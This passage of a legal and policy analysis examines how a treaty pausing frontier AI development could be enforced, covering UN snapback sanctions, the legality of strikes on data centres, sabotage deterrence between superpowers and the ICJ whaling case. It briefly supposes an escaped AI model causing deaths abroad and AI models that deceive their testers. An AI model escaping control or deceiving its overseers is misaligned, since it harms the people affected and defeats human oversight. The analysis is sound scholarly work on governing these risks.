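| What must it prove? | Only that it believed Iran had seriously failed to comply | A finding by independent inspectors, or their report that a state had kept them out |
| Which sanctions return? | Those in six earlier resolutions | A list in the new resolution, beginning with chips and chipmaking tools |
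| When does it expire? | 18 October 2025 | When the pause ends, but never while a complaint is pending |
| Who monitors the sanctions? | A committee and experts whose appointment needs further agreement | A standing panel that only a new resolution can dissolve |

Thirty days might be acceptable for a training run that takes four to six months, provided inspectors discovered it early. The resolution could also suspend chip deliveries as soon as someone filed a complaint.

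The main difficulty is getting the permanent members to accept a snapback that applies to them. In 2015 they gave up some control over sanctions on Iran, a country with no veto. Under an AI treaty, the United States would have to accept that a Chinese complaint could lead to binding sanctions on American companies that Washington could not block, and China would have to accept the reverse. The permanent members might prefer a snapback that exempted them, but that would repeat the inequality of the NPT and leave out the states whose compliance matters most.

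If they did accept it, no one could force a superpower to obey, but other states would have a legal duty to stop supplying it. That duty might matter a great deal because the supply chain for advanced chips is so concentrated. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse to ship ASML's machines to the United States and cite a resolution that the United States had voted for.

### The General Assembly's options

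When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution and recommend collective measures. Any nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly, because that vote too is procedural and cannot be vetoed. A close precedent for an embargo on AI chips dates from May 1951, when the Assembly recommended that all states stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China, whose troops were fighting UN forces in Korea.

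But the General Assembly can only recommend sanctions. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the Security Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace, and that only the Council can order coercive action. A recommended chip embargo would give hesitant governments political cover, but it would not oblige Taiwan's customers or the Netherlands to take part, and it would probably not excuse them from their trade obligations. The Assembly could also ask the court for an advisory opinion on whether a disputed snapback was valid, though it has not done so for Iran.

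Since 2022 the Assembly has also met automatically after every veto. It debated the veto of the Iran panel on 1 October 2026 (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026), but the panel stayed closed.

The Assembly could recommend an embargo only if two thirds of the states voting agreed, and recent votes on AI suggest that this would be difficult. In November 2026 an Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution, co-sponsored by North Korea among others, that calls for wider access to AI and opposes its monopolisation by a few states and companies. The Russian news site CNews (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, so 58% of those voting were in favour. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December. Many of the governments that supported it want more AI sooner, and would be unlikely to vote for a chip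 embargo unless the pause treaty also guaranteed them access to the models and computing power it still allowed.

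## Military strikes on nuclear facilities: could force to uphold a pause be lawful or legitimate?

When a veto blocks the Security Council, self-defence is the only ground the UN Charter recognises for attacking another state without its consent. The MIRI draft relies on that ground, and under its Article XII a single party could bomb a data centre in another country before any outside body had examined that party's evidence. No government is known to have bombed anything to enforce a limit on AI development. But several have bombed nuclear or chemical weapons sites, and other states' reactions to those strikes are the best guide to how they would react to a strike on a data centre.

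### What Article XII would allow

Article XII states that superintelligence would threaten every party, wherever it was built. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that, because the threat could develop quickly, self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". A party may act on "credible evidence" that a state or private group is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The target may be a party or a non-party. Permitted actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware.

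The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, though it can delay publication for security reasons. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat a measured action as aggression.

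The draft does not say how strong "credible" evidence must be. Under the presumption in Article II, proof of an unauthorised training run above the limit would probably be enough, whatever the developer was trying to build. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. If it finds abuse, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation, though the United States and China could probably each block a finding against themselves. The version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Article XII*) also requires the Council to report to a conference of the parties, which would add publicity but no power to punish.

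The clause on non-parties is badly worded because it applies to activities "in violation of" the agreement's articles, and a non-party cannot violate articles that do not bind it. The clause is presumably meant to cover conduct that would be a violation if a party did it, and its wording should make this explicit because it concerns military force.

Scher and colleagues explicitly mention force in their agreement, which most treaties do not. They explain that deterrence is central to the agreement and works better if governments know what they are risking. Writing the power down also allowed them to attach conditions to it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a coalition should make its readiness to use force very clear so that nobody miscalculates. It adds that if any cause could justify limited military action, or even war, "saving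 the human race ought to qualify".

But openly threatening force can itself be unlawful. Article 2(4) of the Charter bans threats as well as attacks, and the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. A public warning to France that its data centres are targets would therefore be lawful only if bombing them would be.

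### When self-defence begins

Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the court distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their "scale and effects". International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) explains that this test looks at objective facts rather than motives or the type of weapon. The court held that merely supplying arms to rebels in another country does not meet this high threshold. A state acting in self-defence must also report to the Security Council and bears the burden of justifying the force, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) emphasises.

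Read literally, Article 51 allows a state to defend itself only once an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers instead accept an older rule from the *Caroline* affair, which allows force against an imminent attack. In 1837, British forces crossed from Canada into New York State and burned the steamboat *Caroline*, which had been supplying Canadian rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the principle but maintained that the raid had met it. Under this rule, a state may strike a fleet that is about to attack it, but not a neighbour that is building warships it might use one day.

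Some governments and lawyers want a looser test for nuclear weapons and terrorism. They would call an attack imminent if the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it, even if the attack is months away. Others reject any right to strike first. The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell, in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, says pre-emptive strikes always break international law unless the Security Council has authorised them. The last-chance test is the most favourable to Article XII, but even it requires that somebody is preparing an attack.

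### Iraq's reactor

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had begun operating. Israel argued that Iraq meant to use it to make bombs, and that a later strike would have spread radioactive material over the city. Twelve days later, the UN Security Council condemned the attack in *Resolution 487 (1981)* as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. All 15 members, including the United States, voted in favour, according to the Council's record.

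The Council gave particular weight to inspections. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, which Israel had never joined, and the IAEA had testified that its safeguards in Iraq were working satisfactorily. The Council called the attack a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors. It imposed no sanctions, and Israel did not open its facilities.

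The strike's effect is disputed. It destroyed the reactor, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that it also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. That programme took a slower technical route, and Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991.

Under a pause treaty, the closest equivalent would be an attack on a declared data centre where inspectors had found nothing wrong. It would probably get a similar reception, and with good reason, because governments will stop declaring data centres if doing so tells attackers where to strike.

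### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists, military bases and leaders on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan about a week later. Israel told the Security Council it had acted in self-defence. According to Völkerrechtsblog, Israel argued that Iran had, among other things, enriched uranium to a level with no civilian justification, obstructed inspectors, and worked on detonators and warheads. But four days after the first strikes, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

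The United States said it was defending Israel, which was already in an armed conflict with Iran, so its legal claim depended on Israel's. It repeated this position in a 2026 memorandum, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls the US and Israeli strikes "manifest violations" of the UN Charter's rules on force. Governments were less united than the Security Council had been in 1981. The United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia condemned Israel, while France and Germany reaffirmed its right to defend itself, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025).

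The book's website cites the American strike under the heading "This method has worked before". The bombing seems to have set the programme back, but inspectors lost most of their access, and eight months later the United States and Israel decided they had to attack again.

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026. According to Just Security's chronology, the attackers killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at targets in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. American officials gave several justifications. The ambassador to the UN described 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks. President Trump said Iran was going to attack first, but the White House's report to Congress did not mention an imminent attack.

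These shifting claims appear in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), by the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen. They had defended the June 2025 operation as part of Israel's response to an ongoing attack by Iran and its allied militias, but they thought the second campaign was much harder to justify. A few lawyers defended it, for example in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). More than 100 experts signed a letter saying the American strikes violated the UN Charter.

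Many Western governments still reacted mildly. Canada and Australia supported the campaign within hours. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies", and Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with the law but called it justified for global security. Spain and Italy called the campaign unlawful, China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

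A coalition that bombed an unpopular government's data centres might therefore escape serious punishment, but that would not make the strike lawful. Such tolerance is also not good evidence of a new customary rule, because several of these governments avoided saying that the law permitted the attack.

### Syria's chemical weapons sites

The strikes on Syria come closest to using force to uphold a treaty ban. On 14 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, a week after a chemical attack killed more than 40 people in Douma. France emphasised that Syria had broken a Security Council resolution and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it had joined in 2013, while the United States spoke mainly of deterring further use of chemical weapons.

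Britain, which gave the fullest legal argument, claimed that a state may use force without Council approval if there is convincing evidence of extreme humanitarian distress, there is no practicable alternative, and the force is limited to what relief requires. Few other states accept this doctrine. The convention does not authorise force, and directs its members to take particularly grave cases to the UN. Russia asked the Council to condemn the strikes as aggression, but only China and Bolivia voted with it. Eight members voted against and four abstained.

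Those votes again show that states tolerated the strikes, but they don't establish a legal rule. Britain's doctrine would also be hard to apply to a training run, because people were already dying in Syria, while a forbidden model still in training would not yet have harmed anyone. It is also unclear whether the strikes worked, since the United States accused Syria of using chlorine again in May 2019.

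### Could training an AI model be an armed attack?

AI training consists of calculations inside a building and has no violent effects in another country. In a post for the Lieber Institute, Corn and Jensen all but ruled out self-defence as a justification for using force against Chinese AI development. The same probably holds for most training runs that a pause treaty would ban, but the law could treat later stages differently.

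| Situation | Would self-defence permit force? |
|---|---|
| A government buys chips for a forbidden run | No, this is only preparation |
| A company starts the run | Almost certainly not |
| Independent evaluators agree that a finished model will attack other countries if released, and its developer is about to release it | Arguably, on the last-chance test |
| An army is about to use a model to disable another country's power grid | Yes, if the effects would resemble those of bombing and nothing milder would stop it |
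| An escaped model is already causing deaths abroad | Possibly, but only if the host country cannot or will not shut it down |

It is also unclear whether the developer's intentions matter. The "scale and effects" test suggests that they do not, but in a 2003 case over American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the court asked whether Iran had aimed a missile and mines specifically at American ships. A laboratory that develops AI in the hope of curing cancer does not intend to harm any state, so its work may not count as an armed attack.

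The laboratory may also be private. Some states claim they may use force against an armed group abroad if the host government is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, describes this doctrine as controversial. It applies only when the group has carried out an armed attack, and a French company does not carry out an armed attack by training a model, even if France refuses to stop it.

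The Charter arguably regulates such preparations poorly. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that international law leaves too much of the peacetime development of disruptive military technology to defence contractors and commanders, and he proposes rules for the preparation stage. A pause treaty would supply some of these rules. That would be safer than stretching "armed attack" to cover research, because a rival could use the broader definition to justify bombing any laboratory it feared.

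Even in lawful self-defence, not every data centre would be a lawful target. The law of armed conflict applies whether or not the decision to use force was lawful, as Klonowska and Schmitt noted in a March 2026 Just Security article on Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. Under that law, an object can be attacked only if it makes an effective contribution to military action. A commercial data centre might not meet that test, however dangerous the model inside it. Article XII requires parties to minimise harm to civilians "subject to mission requirements", which is weaker than the existing rule against excessive civilian harm.

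The civilian harm could be considerable because data centres have many customers. According to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), some banks reported outages after the attacks in the Emirates, and a 2021 fire at one French data centre took more than 3.6 million web pages offline.

### Consenting to force in advance

A government can make foreign military action on its territory lawful by consenting to it, as Iraq did when it asked for help against Islamic State in 2014. Article XII could be read as consent, given years in advance, to an attack that the government in power at the time might oppose.

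The best-known model is Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the Assembly of heads of state decides to do so. The Union has never used this right. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if Burundi refused the force. Burundi refused, and the Assembly declined to send the troops.

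Article XII of the MIRI draft is much broader than the African clause, which covers three grave crimes and requires a collective decision. Article XII lets one party decide alone to use force over a technology that has not yet harmed anyone.

Cyprus had accepted something closer to the draft's approach. Its 1960 Treaty of Guarantee allowed Greece, Turkey and Britain each to "take action" alone to restore the island's constitutional order if they could not agree on a joint response. Turkey relied on that clause to invade in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Lawyers still argue about whether "action" included force. The constitutional order never returned, and Turkish troops still hold about a third of the island. Article XII bans permanent occupation, but the Cyprus treaty also limited intervention to a single purpose, and that limit did not prevent a lasting occupation.

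The ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, so no treaty can set it aside. Consent does not necessarily conflict with the ban, because force that a state genuinely agrees to is not force against that state. The question is harder if a government agreed to strikes in 2027 but objects in 2030 when one is about to happen. The better view seems to be that the later refusal prevails, because otherwise a treaty could take away protection that states are not free to give up. The refusal might break the treaty, and the other parties could then respond with lawful countermeasures.

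Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded, and Article 44 does not allow states to remove the offending clause and keep the rest. If Article XII authorised aggression, which a peremptory norm prohibits, the whole treaty could be void, including its limits on training. A court would probably avoid that result by reading the article as referring only to force that self-defence already permits. Negotiators could remove the risk by stating that nothing in the treaty authorises force contrary to the UN Charter.

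A state that has not joined the treaty has not consented to its terms. If France were such a state and China bombed a French data centre other than in response to an armed attack, France could defend itself and ask its allies for help. The United States might then be obliged under NATO to assist France and under Article XII of the MIRI draft not to treat China's action as aggression. The draft does not specify which obligation would take priority.

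### Does survival outweigh the rule?

The moral argument for force does not depend on any of this. If a training run were certain to kill everyone and bombing were the only way to stop it, a rule against bombing would be indefensible. States have made similar claims before. Shany and Cohen describe a nineteenth-century "right of self-preservation", under which a state's survival could override its legal duties. They suggest that reactions to the war on Iran may mark the right's return, which they consider highly problematic because any government could invoke it. In Just Security's *Self-Preservation and the Erosion of International Law*, Dudant doubts that the right is returning.

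The same two professors also see a parallel between 2026 and Kosovo. In their view, governments tolerated an illegal war because they thought the cause was just and because the Iranian government had killed thousands of protesters in January. Dannenbaum and Hamilton reject both ideas in Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* and warn that loosening the rules would bring back constant war. Their warning applies especially to AI, because governments disagree about the facts as well as the morality. A coalition that bombed a laboratory would have to justify the strike with a forecast of harm, whereas NATO could point to people whom Yugoslav forces had already driven from their homes.

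MIRI argues on the book's website that no government that understood the danger would want to build superintelligence. If so, force would be needed mainly against governments that did not believe in the danger, and they would see a strike as an unprovoked attack.

Anyone who justifies a strike on grounds of survival should also count only the risk that the strike removes. If an attack delays a project by a year and drives it into secrecy, as may have happened in Iraq, humanity faces much the same danger later with fewer inspectors. The delay could be worth having if researchers were about to solve the safety problem, but that would require evidence.

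### Making the attacker answer for it

*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by Buchanan and Keohane, argues that force against distant threats can sometimes be justified to protect basic human rights, but only within institutions that hold governments to account before and after they act. Under the proposal, a government that wanted to strike would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial inquiry after the attack. If the inquiry found the attack unjustified, the attacker would face penalties, such as compensating the victims. States that had opposed a justified attack would have to share its costs. If the Council failed to act, a coalition of democracies could hear the case instead.

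Article XII contains only a weak version of the second half. Parties could strengthen it by requiring independent technical experts to examine the evidence, even if only for 48 hours, and by agreeing in advance that a court could award compensation. An attacker confident of its evidence would lose little by accepting these terms. The coalition of democracies is harder to adapt, because China could not join it and would have little reason to respect its decisions.

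An inquiry after a strike could establish whether the data centre had exceeded the training limit, but probably not whether the destroyed model would have been dangerous. It could therefore reveal that the attacker had bombed the wrong building, but probably not that it had overestimated the danger from a model that did break the limit.

States sometimes attack facilities they have wrongly suspected. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the Clinton administration had linked to nerve gas based on a soil sample. No public evidence has confirmed the link. A data centre would be just as easy to misjudge, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one.

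The other danger is that states will use enforcement as a pretext. *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order*, from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT World Research Centre, points out that American and Israeli officials said they had largely neutralised Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, then cited the same threat in 2026. A promise not to seek regime change, like the one in Article XII, is hard to enforce once a war has started.

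### Threatening sabotage between nuclear powers

The hardest case is a project inside the United States or China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterring such a project through what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would refrain from racing to superintelligence because it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt. A rival would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt training data or the model itself. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI.

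The plan does not require a treaty, and it describes this kind of deterrence as already the default. According to the plan, nobody can currently protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and burying one would raise its total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, using the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage the project enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%. The figures are his own judgement, and he treats the steps as largely independent.

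One of his main objections is that an AI project, unlike a nuclear launch, has no unmistakable moment at which it becomes intolerable, so the leader could keep expanding in small steps. Another is that China might hesitate to attack American soil for fear of retaliation. Supporters reply that deterrence can work without an exact red line, and that an attacker could begin with minor sabotage and leave time for talks.

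According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the threat works only if governments share the belief that moving ahead risks sabotage or war, and it would probably deter them only temporarily because hardware and methods keep improving. Still, the paper argues that an unrestricted race also raises the risk of war, and that a slowdown would give safety researchers more time.

A pause treaty would improve this arrangement by letting each side check what the other was doing before resorting to sabotage. Delaney similarly concludes that even if the threats slowed both countries, each would be tempted to break out in secret unless it could verify the other's activities.

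## The whaling moratorium in court: how judges police an exception to a ban

If a treaty pausing AI development makes exceptions for safety research or medicine, a government that wants to keep training large models could, instead of hiding the training, license it openly and call it one of those. Japan similarly licensed whaling as scientific research for more than 25 years under the ban on commercial whaling, until Australia sued and won at the International Court of Justice in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

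### Two ways around the ban

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling sets catch limits in a schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend by three quarters of the votes cast. Each party has one vote. In July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. It was supposed to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new limits. The limits are still zero, because lifting the moratorium also takes three quarters of the votes.

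Under the convention, a government can avoid such a rule in two ways. One is to object within 90 days, which exempts the government until it withdraws its objection. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium. Japan withdrew its objection in 1986 under pressure from the United States, but Norway kept its objection and has hunted whales commercially since 1993. Payne (2014) notes in *Australia v. Japan* that the moratorium does not bind Norway or Iceland.

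The right to object probably made it easier to pass the moratorium, because no government could have a ban forced on it. In a pause treaty, the same right would let the state that most wanted to continue training exempt itself. Negotiators could follow the Montreal Protocol and treat an objector as a non-party for trade in chips. They could also restrict the grounds for objecting, as the organisation that manages high-seas fishing in the South Pacific does. Its members can object only if a decision discriminates against them or conflicts with international law, and they must adopt an equivalent measure of their own. A panel then reviews the objection. In 2013 a panel took less than three months to find that limits on jack mackerel discriminated against Russia, but that Russia's alternative was not equivalent.

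The second way around the moratorium is Article VIII, which lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales, and the Commission's Scientific Committee can comment on the permit beforehand but cannot refuse it. Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in the first season after the moratorium bound it, and killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 it started a second programme, JARPA II, under which Japan planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year.

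### How the case reached the court

Australia sued Japan in May 2010. Both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance by general declaration. Australia's declaration excluded certain disputes about maritime boundaries, and Japan could rely on that exclusion too. Japan argued that it applied because part of the hunt took place in waters that Australia claimed off Antarctica. The judges unanimously rejected this argument because Japan claimed none of those waters, so the two countries had no boundary to settle.

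In answer to a judge's question at the hearings, Australia's lawyers said it was defending an interest in compliance that all the convention's parties shared. Australia did not claim that the hunt had damaged it. Japan did not dispute that Australia could sue on this basis, and the court did not discuss the question in its judgment. New Zealand also joined the proceedings to argue about what the convention meant, as the court's statute allows any party to a disputed treaty to do.

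### A test of fit between aims and methods

Japan said the state issuing a permit was best placed to judge its scientific value. The court accepted that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions, but held that whether killing whales under the permit is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

The court then asked whether the programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The judges refused to define scientific research or to decide whether Japan's aims were worthwhile, and they did not ask whether a better programme was possible. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2014) points out that they also did not rule on the legality of whaling in general.

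Japan was allowed to have mixed motives. It could sell the meat, which the convention allows, and use the money for research. But it could not raise money by killing more whales than the research required, because the scientific aims alone had to justify the whole programme.

JARPA II passed the first part of the test, since its scientists collected and analysed data systematically. It failed the second for several reasons:

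- **Sample sizes.** The new programme had much the same aims as the old one but doubled the target for minke whales. The target depended heavily on choices that Japan barely explained. To detect a fall of 1.5% a year in the pregnancy rate, for example, its scientists needed 663 whales a year over six years but only 87 a year over twelve. Japan chose six years for minke whales and twelve for the other species, although it wanted to study how the three competed. It also planned to kill 50 fin whales a year when its own calculations called for at least 131.
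- **Actual catches.** Whalers killed no humpbacks, 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and on average about 450 minke whales a year. Japan blamed sabotage by activists, among other things, and said smaller catches could still produce useful results. That made it harder to explain why it needed 850.
- **Alternatives.** Japan produced no study of whether it could kill fewer whales by making more use of methods such as skin samples and satellite tags. A paper from 2007 preferred killing partly because it could recover the cost of the research.
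- **Results.** After killing about 3,600 minke whales, the programme could point to two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of them.

On 31 March 2014 the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII, so the hunt had broken the moratorium and two related rules. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under JARPA II. Australia had also asked for an order against any future permit that was not really for research, but the court thought this unnecessary because the convention already forbade such permits.

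### Did the judges do the science themselves?

The sharpest criticism came from the court's Japanese judge. Owada (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, argued that the convention left governments to design research and the Scientific Committee to assess it. He thought the court should have presumed that Japan was acting in good faith. He preferred a standard from a World Trade Organization dispute over hormones in beef, under which the court would ask whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" supported a government's decision. He thought the majority had made its own scientific assessment by examining sample sizes.

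Owada is right that the judges had to engage with statistics, but they mainly checked Japan's own figures against each other. A court can notice that the plan lists 131 fin whales in one place and 50 in another without knowing how many a study requires. Japan might have struggled under Owada's standard too, since it could not coherently explain some of its numbers.

Judge Abraham agreed that Japan could not be the sole judge of its own permits, but objected that the majority had in effect made Japan prove its innocence (*Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham*, 2014). *Owada and the whale* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015) similarly criticizes the court for never saying openly whether it was reversing the burden of proof. A third dissenter, Judge Yusuf, thought the court should have applied the convention's own rules and guidelines instead of a test of reasonableness that appears in neither (*Dissenting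 Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, 2014).

A pause treaty could avoid the last two objections by writing the test into its text and requiring the government that issues a permit to justify it. That seems fair, because the government chose to use the exception and has most of the evidence.

The choice of standard would matter more for AI than it did for whaling. Qualified researchers disagree so widely about advanced AI that a government could find respectable support for almost any training run, so a court using Owada's standard might approve nearly all of them. But a test that is too strict would block the safety research meant to make ending the pause possible. The court's approach is a sensible compromise, since it leaves the choice of research question to scientists and makes the government explain the size of the run.

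### After the judgment

*Landmark Ruling on Whaling from the International Court of Justice* describes conflicting reports from Japan, which first suggested full compliance and later a brief halt followed by a new lethal programme. The later reports proved correct. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season, then launched a twelve-year programme that dropped fin and humpback whales and cut the minke target to 333. A panel of experts convened by the Commission said Japan had not shown that it needed to kill any whales, but Japan went ahead after doing some more analysis.

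| Antarctic seasons | Minke whales Japan planned to kill each year | Minke whales it killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 to 2004–05 | 300, later 400 | More than 6,700 in total |
| 2005–06 to 2013–14 (JARPA II) | 850 | 853 in the first season, 103 in 2012–13 and 251 in 2013–14 |
| 2014–15 | None | None |
| 2015–16 to 2018–19 | 333 | 333 each season |
| Since 2019–20 | None | None |

The new target was 61% lower than the old one, but Japan met it every season, so the whalers killed more whales each season than in either of the last two seasons before the judgment. The court's order did not prevent this because it covered only JARPA II.

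Australia could not easily sue again, because in October 2015, two months before the fleet sailed, Japan had changed its declaration to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea. In December 2018, a few months after the Commission rejected its proposal to allow some commercial whaling, Japan announced that it would leave the convention. It left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

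Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left the International Whaling Commission, and it now kills fewer whales overall, with 294 taken in 2023 compared with more than 600 in the last full year of its research programmes. The judgment is part of the reason, because it made the Antarctic hunt harder to defend, but demand for whale meat had also been falling for decades and the distant hunt depended on subsidies.

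A state that left a pause treaty after losing a case would probably not scale back in the same way, because demand for more capable AI is growing. The parties could at least make the court harder to escape by giving it jurisdiction in the treaty itself, so that a government could not withdraw its consent while remaining a party. The treaty could also provide that permits issued before a state leaves can still be challenged afterwards.

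### A permit for a training run in Toronto

Suppose a pause treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets each party permit larger ones for safety research. Canada permits a company to train one model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50 times the limit. The company wants to test whether a method for catching AI models in a lie becomes less reliable as the models become more capable. Japan challenges the permit in court.

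The judges could begin with the purpose of the training run. One model cannot show a trend, so they would expect a plan to train or test several models of different sizes. They might also learn that the company plans to test the model for two weeks and sell access to it for three years. The sales would not invalidate the permit, but the company would have to justify the whole run by the two weeks of research alone.

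The judges could next consider the scale of the run. If the company's own calculations show that a series of models up to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reveal any loss of reliability, Canada must explain why it approved a run ten times larger. The judges would not have to decide which size was scientifically best.

The judges could then ask about alternatives, such as the company testing its method first on models whose weights are already public. If nobody in Toronto or Ottawa had considered this, that would count against Canada, as Japan's failure to study non-lethal methods counted against Japan.

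The court could reject this permit without deciding whether the lie-detection method is promising or how dangerous deceptive AI would be. It would probably uphold a permit for five smaller models in a monitored data centre if Canada could explain their sizes.

The same approach works for medical models. A court could ask why a system meant to read X-rays needs to learn programming. If a project is allowed because outside inspectors supervise it, the court could compare the planned supervision with what the inspectors actually did.

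But a determined government could respond to losing in court by writing a better research plan, as Japan did. A pause treaty would also need some fixed limits, such as a maximum size for any exempt training run and a ban on selling the resulting model. The whaling convention has no such sales ban, and Article VIII instead requires permit holders to process the whales they kill as far as practicable.

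The review would also have to happen before training began. JARPA II was in its ninth season when the court ruled, and a company could finish a model and copy it many times in far less time. The MIRI draft is stronger here than the whaling convention, because its international technical body must approve an exception in advance. But it gives other states no way to challenge an exception that suits both superpowers. A court could hear such challenges.

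### Experts and secret evidence

The whaling case shows the value of questioning experts in public. Australia called two scientists and Japan called one, Lars Walløe of the University of Oslo. Each submitted a written statement and faced questions from the other side's lawyers and the judges. Walløe defended the programme's value, but admitted that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly. He called the six-year period "arbitrary" and the plan for fin whales "not very well conceived". These concessions from Japan's own witness helped the court criticise the programme without choosing between rival scientists. But the judges never heard from the people who had designed the programme. In a case about the Toronto permit, judges should insist on questioning the company's researchers.

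Much of the evidence about an AI model would be harder to discuss in public. Canada might have to disclose the company's training methods, weaknesses in its security, or tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The International Court of Justice can ask a state for documents but cannot force it to hand them over. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal.

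In the same case, the judges sent naval experts to the Albanian coast to find out whether lookouts could have seen someone laying the mines, and relied heavily on their report. In the Toronto case, experts chosen by the court could likewise inspect the code and test results inside the data centre, then report whether the run matched the permit without revealing how to reproduce it. Japan would need a chance to question the experts, perhaps through representatives with security clearance. To discourage Canada from using secrecy to avoid scrutiny, the treaty could provide that a permit lapses if the government that issued it refuses the experts access.

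## The International Criminal Court and the Kadi case: enforcement against companies and individuals

If Japan won its case over the Toronto permit, the court's order would bind Canada but not the company that owns the model or the researchers who trained it. Most arms control covers weapons that governments own, but private companies do most frontier AI training, so a pause also needs rules that apply to those companies and their employees.

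### National laws and developers who move

Each party to a treaty usually passes a statute that applies the treaty's prohibitions to people and companies, and its own courts enforce the statute. The United States did this for chemical weapons in 1998. Under Article IX of the MIRI draft, each party would set penalties severe enough to deter restricted research.

National courts can be effective. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,000 tonnes of a chemical for making mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and his final sentence was sixteen and a half years in prison.

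Courts can also read a vague law narrowly. American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the 1998 statute for spreading irritant chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such local crimes. Courts would probably read a ban on "dangerous AI activities" narrowly too, but they would have much less room to do so with a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP without a permit.

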